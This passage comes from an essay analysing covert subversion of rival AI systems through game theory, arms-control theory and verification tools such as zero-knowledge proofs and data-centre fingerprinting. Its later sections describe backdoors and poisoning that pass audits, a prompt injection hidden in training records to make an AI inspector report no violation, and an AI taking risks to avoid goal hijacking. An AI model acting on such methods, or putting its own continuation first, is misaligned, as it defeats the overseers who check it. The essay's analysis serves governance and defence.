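If capture is certain, attacking a restrained rival yields 4 − 3 = 1, so holding back is better. But if A expects B to attack, A still does better by attacking, which yields 1 instead of 0. This is a form of the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will hold back.

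Now suppose the chance of capture is 0.2:

4 − 3 × 0.2 = 3.4

A now gets more by attacking than by holding back, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises with these payoffs whenever the chance of capture is below a third.

Planners may not consider the better outcome, in which neither side acts. Jervis cites a British army memo from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

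So far the game assumes that attacks always work. Let q be the chance that an attack on a restrained rival succeeds, and suppose that a failed attack leaves the attacker with the 3 it would have had anyway, minus the expected penalty of 0.6. Attacking then pays if

4q + 3(1 − q) − 0.6 > 3, which means q > 0.6

More generally, an attack is worthwhile only if q, its chance of working, is more than three times the chance of capture. If it works half the time, the chance of capture must be below one in six. An unreliable attack can therefore be a bad choice even if it is hidden.

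Rivals that expect to deal with each other again have another reason to hold back. Suppose that attacks always work, but that once a player is caught, both attack in every later round, which leaves each of them 2 worse off per round. With a 20% chance of capture, a single attack gains 0.4 now, and holding back is better if the players expect at least one more round on average. With a 5% chance, the gain is 0.85, and they would have to expect eight or nine more rounds. A rival can't punish an attack that it doesn't notice, so secrecy weakens the threat of retaliation, which is the main thing that can sustain cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

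In the basic game, if B is going to attack, A can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by attacking too, but this doesn't reduce the damage from B's attack. If a successful attack also prevented the victim from attacking, A could raise its payoff from 0 to 3.4 by moving first, given a 20% chance of capture. Even a player with no wish to exploit its rival might then strike first out of fear. Hijacking a rival's means of response is therefore much more dangerous than making its research assistant slightly worse.

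### Promises that nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there is always some deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, which arises when one side would later have a reason to break a deal and nobody could force it to keep its word.

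His example is two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help either, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

For two states, Fearon shows that no peaceful division of what they are fighting over is stable if

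(A's chance of winning if it strikes first) − (A's chance if B does) > A's cost of fighting + B's cost

with the costs measured as shares of the prize. Suppose whoever strikes first wins 55% of the time. If fighting costs each side 10% of the prize, either state could expect 45% from attacking, and an even split holds. If a covert attack costs each side only 2%, either could expect 53%. No split can give both of them that much, so a small advantage that was harmless when fighting was expensive now makes peace unstable.

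This applies only to subversion that gives the first mover an advantage, and most kinds probably don't. Fearon also doubts that leaders reason purely in this way. Even in July 1914, he finds, they did not think that one side would always want to attack whatever settlement they reached. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

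Shifts in power create a similar problem. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and its whole future is worth 10 because each year counts for 10% less than the one before. State B has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 20% chance from next year onwards, and a war would cost it 1. Its best options are worth:

- fighting now: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4
- waiting: 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 − 1) = 1.9

The second figure assumes that A gives B the entire prize this year. From next year, A only has to offer B as much as B could get by fighting, and A can't commit to offering more. So B attacks now. As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than an attack. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism causes both preventive wars like this one and pre-emptive attacks like the gunslingers'.

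Subversion makes this problem worse because the victim may not notice the shift in power for a long time. States have sometimes avoided preventive war by letting their neighbours gain territory when they gained it themselves. An attacker could give up a backdoor by revealing it, but couldn't prove that it had no others. A promise not to plant one is just as weak, since the rival may never know if the attacker breaks it. A state that seems to be falling behind for no clear reason may therefore decide to strike while it still can. A victim that suspects nothing has no such motive, so the danger comes mainly from states that suspect or expect subversion, whether or not it has happened.

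Secret advantages can also cause a war by making the two sides disagree about who would win. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon argues that Russia therefore thought Japan was too weak to attack and refused to compromise. Similarly, a state with a hidden backdoor in its rival's military AI would demand concessions that the rival thought absurd, and it couldn't explain why it expected to get them.

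The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed commitment problems and unequal information among seven factors that could make interactions between many advanced AI systems dangerous.

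### Why an attacker might hold back

An attacker usually can't tell whether subversion has worked. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon similarly argues that using advanced AI to destroy a rival's nuclear forces would require an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no way to rehearse the attack under real conditions. An attacker might practise on a stolen copy of the rival's model, but probably not on the people and other systems around it. If ten systems could each order a response, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

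The rival may also find the backdoor and leave it in place, as intelligence services sometimes do with spies they have identified. It could then feed the attacker false information or let the attacker plan an open attack that relies on a backdoor that no longer works.

The attacker's own AI may be compromised too. If a state relies on AI to judge whether its rival is about to attack, someone could provoke a war by corrupting that AI so that it reports threats that don't exist. The culprit might be a third country that wants the other two to fight. An AI can't verify by itself that its goals are intact, so the more common subversion becomes, the less reason anyone has to trust an AI that recommends striking first.

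Subversion can also deprive the attacker of a predictable negotiating partner. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev assured Kennedy that "we are of sound mind and understand perfectly well" that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis cites this as an example of reassurance, since Khrushchev was telling Kennedy that he had no reason to strike first. Such reassurance works only if the side offering it understands its own position and means what it says. An AI with damaged judgement might miss an obvious warning, and the owners of a hijacked one would probably reject any deal it had made once they discovered the hijacking.

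In the worst case, the attack creates a capable system that neither side controls. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI entirely. He compares this to nuclear weapons. Each country might in some cases want to break into the other's nuclear command system, but on the whole would rather it were secure. This is a strong reason not to tamper with the goals of a powerful AI, but a weaker reason not to make a rival's coding assistant slightly less useful.

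### Could subversion replace worse attacks?

A state that can quietly slow a rival's AI project has less reason to bomb it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that people who favour mutual sabotage as a way to restrain the race should oppose the very highest level of security for AI projects. Security that strong could block cyberattacks and make a frightened state more likely to turn to missiles. If a bombing would otherwise be likely, a covert attack that kills nobody is the better outcome.

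Easy attacks such as data poisoning may add to violent ones instead of replacing them. Jervis argues that when states expect wars to be quick, with few losses, they fight more often and are quicker to see others as hostile. A state that would never bomb a foreign data centre might poison the data there every month, and the victim could mistake one of those attacks for preparation for war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four possible futures. In one, countries slow one another's AI projects through sabotage or the threat of it, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in that future as high. That future also has the same problem as MAIM, because projects would have to keep out terrorists while staying open to sabotage by rival states. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous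 AI development, so they have reason to be critical of the alternatives.

### The effects of suspicion alone

An attacker may not need to plant anything. Delaney notes that China could hold back American military use of AI by claiming to have put backdoors in American training runs, whether or not it had done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models with sensitive work. Making such a claim takes almost no effort, and the victim can't easily dismiss it, because a search that finds no backdoor doesn't prove that there isn't one.

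A company that suspects subversion has sensible reasons to isolate itself. It can stop training on other companies' outputs, refuse shared datasets and disconnect its most important systems, which closes some routes of attack. But isolation also leaves the company with less data, and if all companies stop sharing information about failures, each is less likely to hear about an attack that has already hit another.

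Isolation can also make rivals more nervous. Barnett and Scher think a balance based on sabotage stays stable only if countries can see much of one another's AI projects. A rival that can no longer see into a project may try harder to get in, which would confirm the suspicion that led the project's owner to seal it off.

When sabotage is secret, ordinary failures start to look like attacks. An owner who fears sabotage may overestimate the chance that it caused a disappointing training run and retaliate against an innocent rival, which gives that rival a real reason to strike back. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude got into a similar conflict after mistaking one another's work for obstruction.

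The owner also has to decide whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that has to act before it knows who is responsible could therefore easily choose a response that makes things worse.

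### Would a faster or a slower race be safer?

In the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' AI is more dangerous than the AI itself. States are most likely to misjudge one another before artificial general intelligence arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead. Kreps therefore thinks a fast race could be safer than a slow one if it is open enough for rivals to follow one another's progress. Advanced AI could then reduce misunderstandings by simulating crises, for example to warn leaders how an adversary would interpret a blockade.

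Subversion creates two difficulties for this proposal. The signs of progress that Kreps wants states to share, such as test results and the amount of computing power they use, would not reveal whether anyone had tampered with a model. The simulators would also be excellent targets. An attacker who altered a simulator to be slightly too pessimistic about a rival's intentions could push its owner towards war while the owner believed it was acting on good advice.

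Brundage sees speed as the danger. Competition leads companies to spend less time on safety and security, and AI progress over weeks or months could persuade a state that it must strike before a rival's lead becomes permanent. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Kreps assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast, which leaves little time to build the institutions that Kreps's proposal needs.

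Fearon argues in his chapter that a state still able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. Such a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks and, if missile defences improve, find other ways to deliver its weapons. Falling behind in AI therefore shouldn't leave it helpless, so it has less reason to strike first. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction and spread distrust within societies.

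Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion, but it covers less of the problem of subversion. He is not sure what anyone could do about an AI able to manipulate the people who run a nuclear command system. Companies and most states also have no nuclear deterrent. Leaders may also strike because they believe their deterrent is about to fail, even if they are wrong.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy for the United States, AGI Rideout, to make such fears less urgent. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear, so that it could survive setbacks and keep its options open. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

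This approach fits Jervis's point that a state able to survive a surprise attack can risk waiting. In the game above, with a 20% chance of capture, resilience that cut an attack's chance of success from 80% to 50% would also make a restrained rival not worth attacking. But resilience against subversion depends on noticing the damage, which is much harder than noticing a destroyed data centre.

### What changes when the players are AI systems

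These theories assume that each side is a single actor with fixed aims and that defeat can be permanent. All of these assumptions may be wrong for AI systems, though how such systems would behave in this kind of conflict is speculation.

Defeat need not be permanent if the owners have a clean copy of the model somewhere safe. They can restore it, and the restored system can retaliate later, so the threat of future punishment can again support cooperation. However, a copy saved before the attack contains no memory of it, so the restored system would have to learn what happened from people or from records that the attacker may have altered.

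Copying also makes it harder to treat an AI as a single actor. A poisoned file might hijack only some copies of a model, so a rival could be negotiating with some copies that keep their promises and others that don't. A backdoor in the weights could corrupt every copy at once because they all share those weights, whereas a government's officials each have their own mind.

Fearon's account of commitment problems assumes that states understand each other's motives and that those motives never change. The second assumption causes the most trouble here, because goal hijacking changes an agent's motives. A conquered people may still want its freedom, but a hijacked AI might be content with an outcome it would previously have rated at 0. Since a hijacked agent works against what it used to value, an agent that cares about its present goals might fear hijacking more than destruction and take greater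 risks to prevent it. If it cares only that something pursues those goals, and not about its own survival, a safe copy that its owners can restore should remove much of that fear.

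## Can rivals inspect each other without gaining the means to subvert?

Rivals can confirm some facts about each other's AI without learning much that would help them attack it. A developer can prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, for instance, while keeping the weights secret. It is much harder to show that nobody has tampered with the model's goals, because the best searches for tampering need the weights and training data, which would also help an attacker.

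### The cybersecurity dilemma

A state that fears a cyberattack can look for warning signs inside its rival's computers, but the rival may take the break-in for the start of an attack. Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book. As Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, an article about the book, the danger builds up in steps:

1. A precise cyberattack requires long preparation inside the target's network. A state that may want to attack one day, or only to deter, has to break in well in advance.
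2. A purely defensive state also gains by breaking in, because it can learn what a rival is planning. Leaked documents show that the US National Security Agency entered computers that Chinese hackers were using and found their tools, past victims and future targets.
3. The same foothold could serve an attack. The hackers who wiped computers at Sony and Saudi Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intruder would.
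4. The state that discovers the intruder can't tell which purpose it had. It has to judge by how much it trusts the other government and how important the network is.
5. It may assume the worst and strike back, even if neither side wanted a conflict.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, adds a problem of timing. States strengthen their network defences in a crisis, so that is when they are most likely to find an intruder who has been there for years. An intruder's purpose can also change without any visible sign. The study cites some evidence that the hackers behind the first blackout in Ukraine began as spies.

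### How often does this cause escalation?

Erica Lonergan, writing for the Atlantic Council, notes that research using war games, surveys, statistics and case studies has found little evidence that cyber operations cause escalation.

Jon Lindsay suggests some reasons in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a debate about Buchanan's book. A failed attack would expose the access an intruder uses for spying, so the intruder often does better to continue spying quietly. A state that discovers how deeply a rival has penetrated its networks may make concessions because it now expects to lose a war. In the same debate, Nina Kollars points out that victims often don't know whether a government was behind an intrusion, which may discourage them from retaliating.

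Buchanan replied that fear matters more than the facts. In the late 1990s a senior American defence official told Congress that a Russian spying campaign meant the United States was "in the middle of a cyber war". But Buchanan agreed that no cyberattack had yet provoked a military strike.

The record is reassuring about ordinary spying but less so about a military crisis, because the studies could not include one between great powers. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that none had occurred since the United States and China developed these capabilities.

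### What an inspector learns about an AI

Applying the dilemma to AI is an extrapolation, and AI makes the dilemma worse in one respect. An intruder does direct damage to an ordinary network by changing or deleting something, but one who only copies a model's weights can rehearse attacks on the copy, even after being expelled.

An invited inspector poses some of the same risks. The table uses results from the experiments on poisoning, adversarial inputs and detection. None of these experiments involved rival states inspecting each other.

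| Inspector's access | What it can reveal | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the inspector's questions | How the model behaves on those questions, but probably not a narrow secret loyalty | Finding adversarial inputs by trial and error |
| A copy of the weights | Internal signs of a backdoor, and whether the weights match an earlier record | Rehearsing attacks in private, and stealing the model |
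| Training data and filters | Suspicious material and where it came from | Writing poison that passes the filters, and choosing which supplier to infiltrate |
| Live access to training or to running systems | Whether the declared model is the one in use | Timing an attack, and tampering directly if the access allows changes |

In the chip-buying example, an inspector from the first country who read the second system's purchase records would learn what a convincing false record looks like, but would still need a way to insert one. An agreement can grant permission to read without permission to write, meaning to change data, weights or settings. For instance, it can give inspectors a copy of the model on a separate computer.

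Inspectors can still gain write access by accident. Monitoring software on the owner's computers may be able to change files as well as read them. A test question is also an input, so an agent that keeps notes could store something harmful from it. The owner can avoid this by having inspectors test a copy of the agent and deleting the copy afterward. If the inspector supplies a list of the model's failures and the owner trains on them, the inspector has written part of the training data.

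### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that exposure of this kind is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must be enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a cheat. Suppose cheating gains the monitored state 5 if it goes unnoticed and costs it 10 if it doesn't. Cheating doesn't pay if

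5 × (1 − τ) ≤ 10 × τ, which means τ ≥ 1/3

More thorough monitoring also reveals more secrets. Suppose the monitoring state could gain 8τ by exploiting them but would lose a deal worth 4. It keeps the deal if

8 × τ ≤ 4, which means τ ≤ 1/2

Any level of monitoring τ between 1/3 and 1/2 satisfies both conditions. If the secrets were twice as useful to an attacker, the second condition would become τ ≤ 1/4, and no level would satisfy both. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring exposed nothing useful, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

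They find the trade-off in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies, because verifying those limits would have required inspections.

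Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is an especially severe case. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy. An inspector who examined an AI model's algorithms and training data could learn both military and commercial secrets, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces. They therefore reject proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware or a digital watermark.

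Marks like these could make military AI easier to count, but they would not show whether anyone had subverted it. A mark the model could detect might even serve as a backdoor's trigger. Vaynman and Volpe go too far in saying that the security risks of transparency "inevitably" outweigh the benefits, because some newer tools are meant to check a model without revealing it, and rivals have sometimes accepted close inspection. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that expect deception may still risk inspection when a change of leader or social unrest makes the future uncertain.

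The regime of mutual sabotage known as MAIM requires states to watch each other closely, since each has to decide when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises four difficulties:

- Counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in this way.
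- A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it in time.
- Research takes place in many laboratories, which are hard to watch all at once.
- Spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead.

Subversion makes the last difficulty worse, because under MAIM whoever sends the spies is also preparing sabotage. A developer who discovered the spies would be right to see the intrusion as a possible first step in an attack. Agreeing to give inspectors limited access could reduce this suspicion, but only if both sides believed the inspectors' findings were complete.

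### Proving how a model was trained

The simplest of the newer tools is a published hash of the weights. It is very easy to produce and reveals almost nothing about the weights, but it is only as trustworthy as the machine that computes it, and it doesn't show whether the model is poisoned.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways for a developer to prove that a model came from declared data. The developer records the training data and its order, and regularly saves copies of the weights. A verifier can rerun selected stretches of training and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. The developer must also commit to the random numbers in advance, which makes it harder to hide a backdoor in them.

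To check a training record against a secret model's weights, the verifier's computer has to hold the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the weights matched. It estimates that developing this would take one to six years. It also warns that more than one training record might lead to the same weights, so a cheating developer might be able to present a false one.

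A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a computation without seeing the model. The developer publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to specific weights, runs the computation, and produces a proof that anyone can check quickly. Much of the work is proving that very long sums are correct, because multiplying matrices is mostly adding up products. In a method called sumcheck, the verifier sends a random challenge in each round, and the sum that remains to be checked halves in length. A sum of 2^30 terms, about a billion, takes 30 rounds. A developer who lied about the total would almost certainly fail, because its answers would have to fit challenges it couldn't predict.

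Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the computational requirements reported for different systems, but the comparison is rough because the systems used different hardware and inputs.

| What the proof shows | System | Largest model, in weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model processed 2,048 tokens correctly | zkLLM | 13 billion | About 13 minutes |
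| The model generated its answer correctly | Attestable | 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning was correct | VeriLoRA | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| The model scored as claimed on 512 tokens of test text | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The fine-tuning proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same overhead, proving a three-month pretraining run would take 250 years on the same hardware, although a developer could spread the work over more machines. Proving short fine-tuning runs is already practical. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties each step to declared data, needs 16.8 seconds per step for a small add-on. Proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, and a laptop can check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

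*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the tests. The auditor learns the score but not the weights, though the developer learns what the auditor is worried about. The proof uses a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, so a rival would need separate assurance that this copy is the one in use.

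These proofs remain fairly reliable even if someone compromises the tools. A verifier can check a proof with its own software, so corrupting the developer's software shouldn't make a false proof pass. But the developer's software has to read all the weights, and a rival that tampered with it might be able to steal them.

The proofs provide much less evidence about a model's goals. If an attacker had poisoned the declared data, the developer could still honestly prove that it had trained the model correctly on that data. If none of the auditor's tests contained the trigger, a backdoored model could also score very well on them, and the proof of that score would be valid.

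### Hardware and inspectors that both sides can trust

Secure hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single method can rule out hidden flaws that a highly capable attacker planted during a chip's design or manufacture.

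They propose a device that doesn't need a processor trusted by both sides. It sits on the cables into a data centre and computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. The owner keeps the contents, and the inspector receives only the hashes. A passive splitter divides the light in the outgoing cable, so the owner can check that nothing else is being sent. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching contents in a sealed facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one of them with a probability of

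1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The device is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to expose undeclared computing work, but its records could also help a victim of poisoning establish when the bad data arrived. But the device also rewrites parts of each message to remove hidden signals, so an attacker who took control of it might be able to change what enters the data centre.

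Human inspectors are available now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposed systems for enforcing AI agreements and finds that seven would use on-site inspectors and four would use cryptographic proofs of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use. According to work it cites, the most demanding audits are not yet feasible. These would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

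Inspectors who count chips would learn little about subversion, because fine-tuning a backdoor into a model takes far less computing power than training the model did. They might do better by talking to staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that determined states could probably evade methods based on chips and network devices until those methods improve. A whistleblower inside the attacking organisation could also reveal an operation that no examination of the victim's model would find.

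Using inspectors from a neutral country or agency makes it less likely that a rival will exploit what they see. But the rival may recruit one of them, and an inspector with a copy of the weights would be a valuable recruit.

### An AI that reports only a verdict

Nuclear inspectors have used instruments designed to answer one question. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that could distinguish the two missiles by the neutrons from their warheads. The paper adds that there is no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they occur.

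An AI inspector might be a rough substitute. The owner would bring its model's weights and training records to a sealed facility, where the inspector would search them for tampering. The inspector would report only "violation found" or "no violation found", and staff would then destroy its memory while both sides watched. Rivals do not seem to have publicly demonstrated such a system, though Cankaya's design and the proposed trusted data centre include some of its parts.

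A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so even a thousand verdicts could not reveal the model, though they could reveal a weakness. An attacker who could choose the questions would need only 20 yes-or-no answers to find one working trigger among a million candidates, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. An agreement would therefore have to limit how many questions are asked and who chooses them.

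Either side could try to corrupt the inspector. The inspector's maker might build in a backdoor so that it approved any model carrying a certain mark. The owner of the suspect model might hide a prompt injection in the training records, telling the inspector to report no problems. Each side could bring its own inspector and accept a model only if both approved it. But then a dishonest inspector could block a sound model, and the owner couldn't check why without seeing the reasoning that the facility was designed to conceal.

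Even an honest inspector could miss a narrow secret loyalty or an undetectable backdoor, so a finding of "no violation" would not prove that a model was sound. Baker and colleagues recognise a similar gap in AI agreements generally. States could verify that a model scored below an agreed limit on a risk test, but they would need a separate analysis to show that the limit addressed the danger that worried them.
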